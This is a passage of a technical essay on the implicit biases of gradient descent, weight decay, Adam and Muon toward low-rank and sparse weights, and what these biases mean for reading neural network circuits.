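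With L linear layers, one can give each singular direction its own chain of L weights. By the chain formula, a direction with singular value σ then needs a sum of squares of Lσ^(2/L). No other arrangement does better. Write s_i(W) for the i-th largest singular value of a matrix W. Horn's inequality, a standard result about matrix products, implies that

Σ_i σ_i^(2/L) ≤ Σ_i s_i(W₁)^(2/L) · … · s_i(W_L)^(2/L).

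By Hölder's inequality, the right side is at most the geometric mean of ‖W₁‖², …, ‖W_L‖². A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average, so

min ‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_L‖² over all W_L…W₁ = M equals L(σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …).

The number of layers, L, affects which matrices weight decay favors. Suppose two matrices fit the data equally well, one with singular values 3 and 3 and the other with 8 and 0. With two layers, the smallest sums of squared weights that produce them are 12 and 16, so weight decay favors the matrix of rank 2. With three layers the sums are about 12.5 and 12, and with ten layers they are about 24.9 and 15.2, so weight decay favors the matrix of rank 1 in both cases. As L grows, σ^(2/L) approaches 1 for every nonzero singular value σ, so the sum divided by L approaches the rank.

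Gradient flow that starts near zero produces nearly the smallest encoding even without weight decay. It conserves W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ, and when this matrix is zero, both factors have the singular values √σ_i, and the squares of these values across both factors add up to exactly twice the nuclear norm of M. This holds throughout training for whatever M the network currently computes. M therefore determines the encoding up to a rotation of the hidden signals. Researchers have disagreed about which M training finds.

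### Which matrix gradient descent finds

The usual test is matrix completion, in which the loss covers only some entries of an unknown matrix and the learned M fills in the rest. A more general version replaces the entries with linear measurements, each a weighted sum of entries. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues recovered a 50 by 50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 random measurements, although nothing in the network or the loss limited the rank. They conjectured that as the step size and the initial weights shrink toward zero, gradient descent converges to the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the data, provided the limit exists and fits the data.

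They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that multiplying them in any order gives the same result. Such matrices share their eigenvectors. If M starts at α times the identity, its eigenvalue in each shared direction is αe^(2g), where g is the total push that training has given to that direction. An eigenvalue that starts at a tiny α reaches a moderate size only if 2g is about log(1/α). With 10% less push, it ends at about α^0.1, which goes to zero as α does. Only the directions with the greatest push therefore survive, which matches the optimality condition for the smallest nuclear norm.

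Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, doubted that any norm could describe the general case and analyzed the path of training instead. In a network of L linear layers with balanced initial weights, each singular value of M obeys

dσ_i/dt = L σ_i^(2−2/L) g_i,

where g_i is the rate at which the loss falls as σ_i grows. With one layer the factor in front of g_i is 1. With two layers it is 2σ_i, so for equal g_i a singular value of 0.01 grows 100 times more slowly than one of 1. With three layers it grows 464 times more slowly. Large singular values pull ahead while small ones barely move, and the gap widens with depth.

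The experiments used random 100 by 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. Gradient descent and nuclear-norm minimization gave the same answer when many entries were observed. When few were observed, gradient descent found matrices with a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank than nuclear-norm minimization did. Using three layers instead of two lowered the effective rank further.

However, depth doesn't always lower the rank. Arora and colleagues also proved that when the measurements commute and training starts at a small multiple of the identity, gradient flow minimizes the nuclear norm at every depth, again provided that the limit exists and fits the measurements. In one of their examples, gradient flow ends at a diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 and then zeros, which has rank 2. Changing the two entries that link the first two coordinates from 0 to ε leaves the fit unchanged and changes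 the first two singular values to 1 + ε and 1 − ε. At ε = 1 the matrix has rank 1, and the smallest sum of squared weights that produces it with three layers is about 4.8 instead of 6, but gradient flow doesn't reach it.

Minimizing a norm and minimizing rank can conflict even when a matrix has only one missing entry. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, study the 2 by 2 matrix with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where x is unobserved. Its determinant is −1 for every x, so its two singular values multiply to 1. At x = 0 both are 1, and at x = 100 they are about 100 and 0.01. A small norm therefore requires a moderate x, while a low effective rank requires a very large one. Razin and Cohen proved that, with probability at least one half over the random initial weights, every norm of the learned matrix goes to infinity as the loss goes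 to zero, while the matrix gets ever closer to rank 1.

The sign of the determinant explains this. By the growth equation, a singular value slows down as it approaches zero and never reaches it in finite time, so the determinant of M keeps its initial sign. If that sign is positive, M₁₁M₂₂ stays above M₁₂M₂₁. As M₁₂ and M₂₁ approach 1 and M₂₂ approaches 0, M₁₁ must exceed roughly 1/M₂₂ in size, which grows without bound. In *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024), Razin changes the observed 0 to a small number ε. The norms then stay finite, but for small enough ε they end arbitrarily far above their minimum. With ε = 0.001, a positive determinant requires x to be at least 1,000, although an x near zero would fit the observed entries with far smaller weights.

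Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, describe the process as greedy. Near zero, the loss is almost linear in M, and each direction of the weights grows exponentially at its own rate. The fastest direction soon dwarfs the others, which makes M almost rank 1. If no fit is available where this first phase ends, training lingers there until a second direction has grown, and continues in this way until the data fit. The process is easiest to see when the loss covers every entry of the target and M starts at α times the identity. Each singular value then follows

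σ_i(t) = αμ_i / (α + (μ_i − α)e^(−2μ_i t)),

where μ_i is its value in the target. For targets of 4, 2 and 1 and α = 10^(−6), the singular values reach half their final size at about t = 1.9, 3.6 and 6.9. In between, M is close to a matrix of rank 1 and then of rank 2.

Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow in a two-layer network follows this greedy path as the initial weights approach zero, under technical conditions that include one direction growing strictly fastest. They refute the nuclear-norm conjecture with a 4 by 4 matrix completion problem. The fit with the smallest nuclear norm has rank 2, with singular values 202 and 198, but gradient flow from near zero finds a rank-1 fit with singular value 20,002. By the depth-L formula, the rank-2 matrix allows smaller weights at every depth up to 13 layers. Weight decay in a two-layer network therefore favors the rank-2 matrix over the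 rank-1 matrix that gradient flow finds without weight decay.

Depth also affects how small the initial weights must be. Li and colleagues prove that when training starts from a multiple of the identity, the early greedy path depends much less on the initial scale with three or more layers than with two. This makes low rank more likely at the scales people use in practice.

### ReLU networks

An activation between the layers can remove the low-rank preference. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, train a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs on two examples. A first layer of rank 1 could fit both examples if its neurons pointed in opposite directions and each switched on for one input. But when the inputs are more than 90 degrees apart and the targets are linearly independent, gradient flow from small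 weights never converges to such a fit. A neuron that is on for only one input moves along that input, so the two neurons end up less than 180 degrees apart. In an experiment with inputs about 91 degrees apart, 79 of 288 runs fit the data, and none of those 79 had a first layer close to rank 1.

Timor and colleagues also prove that if a network is deep enough and its weights are as small as possible, its weight matrices are close to rank 1 on average. Suppose a network with k layers fits the data and none of its weight matrices has a norm above B. Of the deeper networks with L layers that also fit, the result concerns the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. In each of its layers, the ratio of the largest singular value to the matrix norm is 1 if the matrix has rank 1 and less otherwise. Under mild conditions on the data, the average of this ratio over the layers is at least (1/B)^(k/L).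 For k = 3 and B = 5, the bound is 0.45 with six layers and 0.85 with 30.

The proof compares this network with one that does all its computing in the first k layers and then passes the answer along a chain of single neurons. Because the bound applies to the average across layers, a few layers could still have high rank and do all the computing. A similar bound holds for classifiers with the largest margin, but gradient flow does not always reach such a classifier.

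Jacot extends rank from matrices to functions. As the number of layers L grows, the representation cost divided by L approaches a kind of rank, which Jacot conjectures to be the bottleneck rank. This is the smallest k such that one piecewise linear map can compress the input to k numbers and another can compute the function's output from them. For a linear function, it equals the ordinary rank. Jacot also proves that in very deep networks with the smallest weights, almost every weight matrix has about k singular values near 1 and the rest near zero. A function with low bottleneck rank can still be complicated. If a function depends on its inputs only through their sum, its bottleneck rank is 1, however complicated its dependence on the sum.

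Galanti and colleagues derive a bound from the training steps themselves, without assuming that training reaches an optimum. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a batch of B examples. In a fully connected layer, one example contributes the gradient δfᵀ, where f is the layer's input and δ is the slope of the loss in the layer's output. This matrix has rank 1, so the gradient G of the whole batch has rank at most B. With weight decay the update is

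W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηG.

After n steps, the contribution of the earlier weights has shrunk by a factor of about e^(−ηλn). This factor falls below a tolerance ε once n reaches log(1/ε)/(ηλ). Up to that tolerance, W is then a sum of n recent gradients, and its rank is at most

B log(1/ε)/(ηλ).

Smaller batches, larger steps and stronger weight decay all lower the bound. In experiments with ResNet-18, an image network, they were also associated with a lower measured rank. But the bound is very loose. With a batch of 128, η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and ε = 0.01, it allows a rank of about 12 million, while a layer 1,000 neurons wide cannot have a rank above 1,000. Convolutions and attention layers loosen it further, because one example passes through the same matrix at many positions and each position adds a rank-1 term to the gradient. If matrices trained with such settings have low rank, the gradients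 from different steps must share most of their directions.

In *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) find that when a fully connected network is trained to classify inputs into C classes, most of the change in each hidden weight matrix stays within a subspace of 2C dimensions. This subspace depends only on the initial weights and the first gradient. For two-layer networks in which only the first layer trains, they prove a bound on how much each step can change the weights outside the subspace. In experiments, they find the same pattern in deeper networks, though it is weaker with ReLU and with the Adam optimizer.

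They also built networks that use only the predicted subspace. On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing photographs in ten classes, they replaced layers 784 neurons wide with layers of width 20 and matched the full network's accuracy. This worked only if training started in the predicted subspace. When they used 20 random directions instead, training got stuck at a much higher loss. The result applies to the changes in the weights rather than the finished weights, because without weight decay the random initial values largely remain in the other 764 dimensions.

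### Ranks measured in trained networks

Rank falls during training in many practical networks. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tracked the singular values of an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recognizer and a transformer language model. The effective rank of nearly every matrix fell during training, and stronger weight decay lowered it further. Removing the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the final layer kept performance close to the full model's. Networks that memorized random labels had much higher rank than those trained on true labels. Linear network theory does not fully explain these findings, because it assumes that the singular vectors of neighboring layers line up, and Yunis found only weak alignment.

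The collapse can be nearly complete in small models. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracks the query matrix of a transformer trained on Dyck, a task about balanced brackets. The matrix's three largest singular values started at about 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. After 20,000 steps with weight decay, the largest in one run was 1.24 and the second was below 0.001. In runs without weight decay, the gap between the top two never exceeded 0.14.

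In these runs, most of the collapse came after grokking, the delayed jump in accuracy on new examples, so weight decay was changing how the network encoded a solution that already generalized. On modular addition, by contrast, Yunis saw the rank and the error on new examples drop at the same time.

In language models, weight decay clearly lowers the rank of the attention pairs, as the nuclear-norm identity predicts. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) reports that stronger weight decay greatly reduced the rank of the query–key and value–output products in transformers with 125 million parameters. Performance was best with a weight decay of about 0.1 on the attention weights and began to fall above that. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) also finds that weight decay lowers the rank of attention matrices in OLMo models, but longer training does not.

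For a matrix that is not part of a linear pair, ordinary weight decay does not directly push toward low rank. It multiplies every singular value by the same factor, so a decay of 1% turns singular values of 5 and 0.02 into 4.95 and 0.0198, keeping their ratio the same. A nuclear-norm penalty subtracts the same amount from each, and subtracting 0.01 would leave 4.99 and 0.01. Andriianov and colleagues compared the two in language models with 124 million to 500 million parameters, using an approximate version of the nuclear-norm step.

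They then replaced each weight matrix with a product of two thinner ones. With a 4% increase in loss allowed, this compressed a 500-million-parameter model only 1.14-fold after training with ordinary weight decay, compared with 1.89-fold after training with the nuclear-norm penalty. In a smaller, 257-million-parameter model, the nuclear-norm penalty cut the mean effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised the loss by 1.1%. Factoring a square matrix saves space only if its rank is below half its width, so the small saving under ordinary weight decay suggests that the matrices still used a large share of their directions.

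### Directions and what they mean

A layer of rank k passes on only k independent numbers, so someone reading the weights can ignore every other direction. But the rank doesn't determine which k numbers would make sense to that reader, because a rotation can mix the hidden signals between two consecutive linear layers without changing the rank or the norm.

M determines its singular vectors up to sign when its singular values are distinct and nonzero, but these vectors need not match the features a layer computes, because singular vectors are always perpendicular and features need not be. Suppose a layer computes two features of its input, p = x₁ and q = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Its matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with singular values of about 1.26 and 0.63. The corresponding directions give p + q and p − q, up to scale, so someone who reads the layer through its singular vectors finds neither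 p nor q itself.

Low rank can make a layer harder to read. If a network uses three features and a layer has rank 2, the features must overlap in a plane, so measuring one usually picks up some of another.

The networks that researchers have examined don't show that low rank is enough to make a network readable. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a modular addition network, and Yunis notes that its weights are low-rank. But the rank fell similarly in a 12-layer network that classifies handwritten digits, and Yunis describes that network as difficult to reverse-engineer.

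Low rank excludes encodings that need more directions than training leaves, but not tangled or obfuscated encodings that fit within those directions. For example, anyone can copy a network with 20 neurons per layer into one with 1,000 by setting the extra weights to zero. The copy computes the same function, and every weight matrix has a rank of at most 20, even if nobody can read the original. Language models trained with ordinary weight decay seem to keep far more than 20 directions per layer, so their ranks leave room for much larger unreadable encodings.

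## Sparsity

A low-rank matrix can still connect every neuron to every other. The 100 by 100 matrix whose entries are all 0.01 has rank 1 and 10,000 nonzero entries, while the identity matrix of the same size has rank 100 and 100 nonzero entries. Someone tracing a computation through the weights has far fewer connections to follow in the identity matrix. A bias toward low rank therefore does not imply a bias toward sparse weights, and a claim that gradient descent favors sparse weights needs separate evidence.

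### Diagonal linear networks

The simplest model in which gradient descent produces zeros is the diagonal linear network. It multiplies each input x_i by its own chain of weights and adds up the results, so it computes β·x, where β_i is the product of the weights in chain i. Chains of equal positive weights can't produce a negative β_i, so researchers usually give each input a second chain, which the network subtracts. With two layers this gives

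β_i = u_i² − v_i².

Suppose every u_i and v_i starts at α, so that β starts at zero. If g_i is the slope of the loss in β_i, gradient flow changes u_i at the rate −2g_i u_i and v_i at the rate 2g_i v_i. Let p_i be the total of −g_i over the whole of training, that is, the push that β_i has received. Then u_i = αe^(2p_i) and v_i = αe^(−2p_i), so

β_i = α²(e^(4p_i) − e^(−4p_i)).

As in matrix factorization with commuting measurements, a tiny α lets only the entries with the largest push reach a moderate size.

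With the same single training example as before, x = (1, 2) and y = 5, β₂ gets twice as much push as β₁ because the pushes are proportional to the inputs. With α = 0.01, training ends at about (0.016, 2.49), close to (0, 2.5), which has the smallest sum of absolute values of any exact fit. With α = 1, it ends at about (0.92, 2.04), close to (1, 2), the minimum-norm solution that gradient descent finds with a single layer of weights.

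Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, restate the general result, which Woodworth and colleagues proved for gradient flow. With two layers, the limit is the exact fit with the smallest value of

Σ_i α² q(β_i/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(z² + 4) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For entries much smaller than α², each term is about β_i²/(4α²), so with a large α, training minimizes the sum of squares. For entries of ordinary size and a very small α, each term is roughly |β_i| log(1/α²), so training minimizes the sum of absolute values, known as the ℓ1 norm. Minimizing this norm usually recovers sparse solutions, and engineers have long used this to reconstruct signals from few measurements. In one of Bartolomaeus and Rauhut's experiments, gradient descent had 20 measurements of 100 unknowns, three of which were nonzero. Starting from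 β_i = 10^(−5), it recovered those three and left the rest near zero.

With more layers, the bias appears at larger starting values. The paper builds on a bound by Chou and colleagues for networks without the subtracted chains. Suppose 100 entries start at 10^(−5) and the smallest ℓ1 norm that fits the data is 1.5. With very small steps, the bound implies that the ℓ1 norm of the learned β is at most 63% above that minimum for two layers and 11% for three.

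Gradient flow in these regression problems approaches the smallest ℓ1 norm at every depth of two or more layers. By the chain formula, weight decay in a network with L layers would instead penalize the sum of |β_i|^(2/L), and this penalty favors zeros more strongly as L grows. Vardi reports the same exponent for classification, where diagonal networks of depth L favor a large margin relative to that sum. Training can still settle on an even split, as in the two-channel example with equal starting weights.

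### Step size and gradient noise

These results assume infinitely small steps. With a step size of η, each step multiplies u_i by 1 − 2ηg_i and v_i by 1 + 2ηg_i. Gradient flow would keep the product u_i v_i at α², but each finite step multiplies it by 1 − 4η²g_i². With η = 0.1 and a slope g_i of 1, 50 steps reduce the product to 13% of its initial value. Finite steps thus act like a smaller α, but only for entries with steep slopes.

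This doesn't necessarily make the solution sparser. The penalty on a nonzero β_i is about log(1/α²) per unit, so it rises as the effective α for that entry falls. In full-batch training, the steep slopes occur mainly in entries that end up nonzero, so large steps raise the penalty on the entries that must be nonzero in the sparse solution.

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut reach the same conclusion for any number of layers. They prove that gradient descent with suitably bounded steps converges to the point that gradient flow would reach from a slightly different start, and that this shift in starting point grows at most linearly with the step size. In their experiments, the scale of the initial weights mattered much more than the step size, whose effect seemed almost negligible.

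They extend the theorem to stochastic gradient descent, whose small batches make the slopes noisy. In two-layer networks, the product rule above suggests that this noise favors sparsity. Noisy slopes are nonzero even in entries that should end at zero, so they shrink u_i v_i everywhere, which has the same effect as a smaller α. The noise disappears once the network fits every example, which limits its effect. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut expect the largest shifts to remain in the entries that moved most during training, so noise may not help much either.

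In a diagonal network, sparsity concerns which inputs the function uses. Networks with ReLU neurons have an analogous preference about which neurons they use.

### Weight decay in two-layer ReLU networks

Consider a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ_j a_j ReLU(w_j·x). By the balancing rule, a_j² + ‖w_j‖² is at least 2|a_j|‖w_j‖, and rescaling the neuron reaches equality without changing the function. The smallest weight-decay penalty over all such rescalings is therefore

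(λ/2) Σ_j (a_j² + ‖w_j‖²) = λ Σ_j |a_j|‖w_j‖.

This favors few neurons because the penalty is again an ℓ1 norm, but in different variables. If we split each w_j into its length and its direction d_j, and write c_j = a_j‖w_j‖, the network becomes f(x) = Σ_j c_j ReLU(d_j·x), and the penalty becomes λ Σ_j |c_j|. The selection is now from all possible neuron directions instead of from the inputs.

For n training examples, some network with the smallest penalty uses at most n directions. Suppose an optimal network uses more. Each neuron's outputs on the training set form a list of n numbers, and more than n such lists are always linearly dependent, so we can change the c_j together in some proportion without changing any training output. The penalty changes linearly until some c_j reaches zero. It can't fall, because the network is already optimal, and it can't rise, because the opposite change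 would then lower it. The penalty therefore stays constant, and continuing the change eventually brings some c_j to zero, which removes that neuron.

The argument shows that a sparse optimum exists, but other optima may use more neurons. For example, ReLU(x − 2) and ½ReLU(x − 1) + ½ReLU(x − 3) are equal except when x is between 1 and 3. If no training input falls in that interval and the penalty excludes the bias terms, the two functions have the same loss and the same penalty, although the second uses two neurons instead of one.

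With several outputs, a_j becomes a vector and the penalty uses its length. One shared neuron then has a smaller penalty than two separate ones. For example, if a neuron has an incoming weight of 1 and sends its value to two outputs, each with weight 1, rescaling can reduce its sum of squared weights to 2√2, or about 2.83. Two separate neurons need 4. Weight decay thus favors sharing neurons, even between outputs that are largely unrelated.

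### The cost of duplication and cancellation

As with 6·ReLU(x), splitting a neuron into balanced copies doesn't change the penalty. For example, a neuron with both weights equal to 1 has a sum of squares of 2, and so does any set of balanced copies that replaces it. The penalty favors few distinct directions but doesn't limit how many neurons share one.

Useless cancellation does increase the sum of squared weights. Two neurons with the same direction and contributions of +c and −c cancel exactly, but their squared weights sum to at least 4|c|. Once the network fits the data exactly, the gradient of the loss is zero, so the pair would stay without weight decay. Weight decay shrinks each contribution by a factor of (1 − ηλ)² per step, which halves it about every 6,900 steps when η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005.

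Duplicating a path can increase the sum of squared weights in deeper networks. A path of four weights with product 1 has a smallest sum of squares of 4, reached when every weight is 1. If two separate parallel paths each supply a product of ½, the chain formula gives a smallest total of 2·4·(½)^(1/2), or about 5.66, which is 1.41 times as large. For k separate copies of a path with L weights, the factor is k^(1−2/L), which is 1 for two layers and approaches k as L grows.

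However, this extra penalty disappears if the copies are connected to each other. Suppose each of the three hidden neurons in the path becomes two neurons, and each new neuron connects to both neurons in the next hidden layer. Setting the first and last weights to 0.71 and the weights in between to ½ gives the same output.

| Encoding of the depth-4 path | Sum of squares | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
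| One path | 4 | 4 |
| Two separate copies | 5.66 | 8 |
| Two copies of each neuron, fully connected | 4 | 12 |

Weight decay favors the duplicated encoding with more connections. Someone reading the weights would probably prefer the separate copies, because each path makes sense on its own. So even where depth leads weight decay to penalize duplication, the penalty applies to separate copies, and a more entangled arrangement avoids it.

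### Sparse in which basis

The two-layer penalty doesn't depend on the number of connections either, so a network with few neurons can still have many connections. A neuron with one incoming weight of 1 and a neuron with 100 incoming weights of 0.1 both have ‖w‖ = 1, so they receive the same penalty. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights would be ten times as large for the second neuron's incoming weights.

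The architecture also affects which zeros training produces. Vardi notes that convolutional linear networks, which slide the same weights along the input, favor a β with few frequencies when trained as classifiers. A pure sine wave over 100 points contains only one frequency, although nearly all of its entries are nonzero. Fully connected linear networks favor a small Euclidean norm, which does not favor zeros in either the entries of β or its frequencies.

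In a nonlinear network, the activation makes the neurons a special basis, because rotating the signals before a ReLU generally changes the function. This may be why individual neurons sometimes make good units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues find that the neurons in a language model's fully connected layers are as sparse a basis as the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. The result suggests that ordinary training leaves some sparsity in how many neurons take part in a behavior, but a behavior that involves few neurons can still depend on dense weights.

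Even easily recognized features can have dense connections. Layers in a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on interpretability, describes interference weights, which arise when the stream carries more features than it has dimensions. For instance, three features in a plane can at best point 120 degrees apart, and each then has a dot product of −0.5 with the other two. As a result, some apparent connections in the weights are irrelevant or even harmful to the model's behavior.

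One way to exclude such connections is to require most weights to be exactly zero. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* presents this as a straightforward way to ensure that interactions between features are sparse. Activation sparsity only limits how many neurons are active on a given input, so the weights can still be dense.

### Transformers with sparse weights

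In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code with a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights. After every step of AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The models started dense, and the limit usually tightened over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A smooth penalty on the number of nonzero weights gave slightly worse results than the hard limit.

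To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that reached a fixed loss with everything else held at its average value. They measured the size of this circuit by counting the nonzero weights connecting its parts. At equal loss on the training text, the circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense ones.

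The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the quote and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. These components have only 32 other connections to the rest of the network, so someone might be able to find the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

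Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. One model measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This shared weakness suggests that the dense models may use a related method, even though their weights are harder to read.

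The sparse models still contained some redundancy and tangling. In the bracket circuit, one attention layer largely repeated the work of the previous layer, even though every extra connection counted against the limit. For harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several neurons that also had other uses, though much less than in dense models.

Small circuits are also weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports a replication on short stories, in which sparse models clearly had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. But the pruning method could also find circuits for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. In another test, pruning often found a circuit that failed whenever two names in a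 sentence had the same gender, while the full model got 81% of those cases right. A small circuit can therefore leave out part of what the network computes. These problems come from pruning rather than sparse training, and they don't overturn the comparison with dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Part of the difficulty is hardware. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers perform about 989 trillion operations per second, but they are inefficient when the zeros fall in irregular patterns. The chip's other units perform about 60 trillion. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes weight-sparse training as much more expensive than ordinary training, and says it remains challenging to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

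### Why ordinary training leaves weights dense

If ordinary training strongly favored few connections, researchers wouldn't have to delete weights after every step. Gao and colleagues needed the hard limit even though they used weight decay in their sparse models. This fits the arithmetic above, since the squared penalty can be the same for one large weight as for many small ones. The need for a hard limit counts against the first premise of the argument from training bias if sparsity means few connections, but not if it means few neuron directions.

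Dense weights may also achieve a lower loss than sparse ones. Gao and colleagues found that, in models of a fixed total size, sparser weights led to smaller circuits but worse predictions. A dense model can pack more features into the same neurons and channels, and gradient descent will use that capacity if it lowers the loss. When the researchers widened the network but kept the same number of nonzero weights, both predictions and circuits improved. Dense models could therefore be hard to interpret partly because they have too few neurons and channels for their features.

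However, extra space is not enough by itself. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories in which only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each fully connected layer could be active at once. This limit makes activations sparse rather than weights. They then had another language model describe what activates a neuron and use only that description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new text. The predictions were 87% accurate for the sparse model, compared with 50% for guessing. They were 67% accurate for an equally wide model trained without the limit, and 61% for a narrower dense model with the same loss as the sparse one. Ordinary training therefore gained only a little from the extra width. The residual stream had only 256 dimensions in all of these models, so crowding there may still have encouraged mixed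 neurons.

The same researchers trained a dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the dense layer mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons, and its weights reflected that mixture. Training alone can thus give a tangled encoding to a function that also has a fairly readable one, without deliberate obfuscation. Because the dense layer was a compressed version of the sparse one, this result shows what happens when neurons are scarce and is weaker evidence about networks with more neurons than they need.

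In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set weights to zero one at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters. A weight passed only if its rule also worked on new text. Among nonzero weights, 15% passed in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in a second sparse model. The pass rate was 1.5% in the second model's dense counterpart and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model.

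The test disadvantages dense models, because removing one of many small weights barely changes the output and leaves little to explain. A dense network could still have a simple structure that is visible only across many weights. But most weights in the sparse models also failed the test, and even among those with large effects, only about a quarter had a reliable short description. Forcing most connections to zero therefore makes a network easier to interpret, but not fully interpretable.

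## Whether the results hold for Adam and for weight decay as used in practice

Most of the theorems above describe plain gradient descent run to convergence. Developers usually train large language models with AdamW, or more recently Muon, and stop after a limited number of steps. These optimizers can keep a different norm small than gradient descent does. They also differ in whether they treat rotated versions of the same encoding alike, which affects whether features end up in single coordinates or spread over many.

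### Adam depends on the choice of coordinates

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Its update is

θ ← θ − η m/(√v + ε),

where the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives all weights steps of similar size, whether their gradients are large or small. At the first step, after a correction for starting the averages at zero, m/√v is simply the sign of the gradient, so every weight moves by about η.

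Because Adam squares each coordinate of the gradient separately, its path depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of gradient descent. If the gradient in two weights is (3, 1), gradient descent moves along (3, 1), while Adam's first step changes both weights equally, along (1, 1). If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (2.83, −1.41), and Adam moves along (1, −1) in the new axes. That is the direction (1, 0) in the old axes, so only the first weight changes.

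This dependence affects how well Adam trains. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that some random rotations of the parameter space degrade Adam's performance, while other rotations preserve or improve it.

### Steepest descent under a norm

One can derive several optimizers from the same small problem. Among all changes Δ to the weights of a limited size, find the one that lowers the loss most, to first order:

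minimize ∇L·Δ subject to ‖Δ‖ ≤ η.

With the Euclidean norm, the steepest-descent step Δ points down the gradient. If the norm is the largest entry of Δ in absolute value, every entry can move by the full η, so the step is −η times the sign of each gradient entry. Adam approximates this step. If the norm is the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of a matrix, the step is the negative gradient with all its nonzero singular values set to η. Muon takes this step, using a running average of the gradient.

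Minimizing the largest-entry norm works against sparsity. With the single training example x = (1, 2) and y = 5, sign steps from zero raise both weights equally and end at about (1.67, 1.67), the exact fit whose largest entry is smallest. Gradient descent ends at (1, 2), and the diagonal network with small initial weights ends near (0, 2.5).

This norm can even favor a tangled encoding. Inserting a 45-degree rotation into a pair of 2 by 2 identity layers leaves the sum of squares and the spectral norm unchanged, but lowers the largest entry from 1 to 0.71. With four signals, a suitable rotation lowers it to 0.5. In both cases, the encoding that mixes the signals most evenly has the smallest norm.

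How closely Adam follows the largest-entry norm depends on the learning rate. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) reviews results in which Adam is biased toward a large margin relative to that norm if the learning rate falls fast enough. For deep linear networks with more than two layers and a constant learning rate, the paper proves that no fixed squared norm describes Adam's bias. The loss falls so fast that v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, soon consists mainly of contributions from old gradients, which all shrink at the same rate. The ratios between the step sizes of different weights then stop changing, at values that depend on the path training has taken so far.

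In this case, Adam still favors a small weighted sum of squares, with coefficients set by the frozen step sizes, so the layers need not balance. In a chain of two weights, if the first weight's coefficient is four times the second's, the first weight ends up half as large as the second.

### Weight decay as a cap

AdamW shrinks every weight by a factor of 1 − ηλ separately from the Adam step, so the division by √v doesn't affect the shrinking. This is no longer equivalent to a penalty on the sum of squared weights. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) proves that AdamW can converge only to KKT points of the problem of minimizing the loss while keeping every weight at most 1/λ in absolute value.

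Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, prove a matching result for Muon, which caps the singular values of each weight matrix at 1/λ. If a matrix starts above the cap, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − ηλ. They point out that the steepest-descent interpretation leaves out momentum and does not extend naturally to decoupled weight decay. *LionMuon* (2026) alternates Muon's steps with sign steps and notes that Muon's cap is the tighter of the two, since no entry of a matrix can exceed its largest singular value.

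Neither cap limits the rank or the number of nonzero weights. The constrained problem does not favor one encoding of a function over another if both are below the cap. It also doesn't tie the weights to the training examples the way the equation for ordinary weight decay does, because the only condition on a weight below AdamW's cap is that its gradient is zero.

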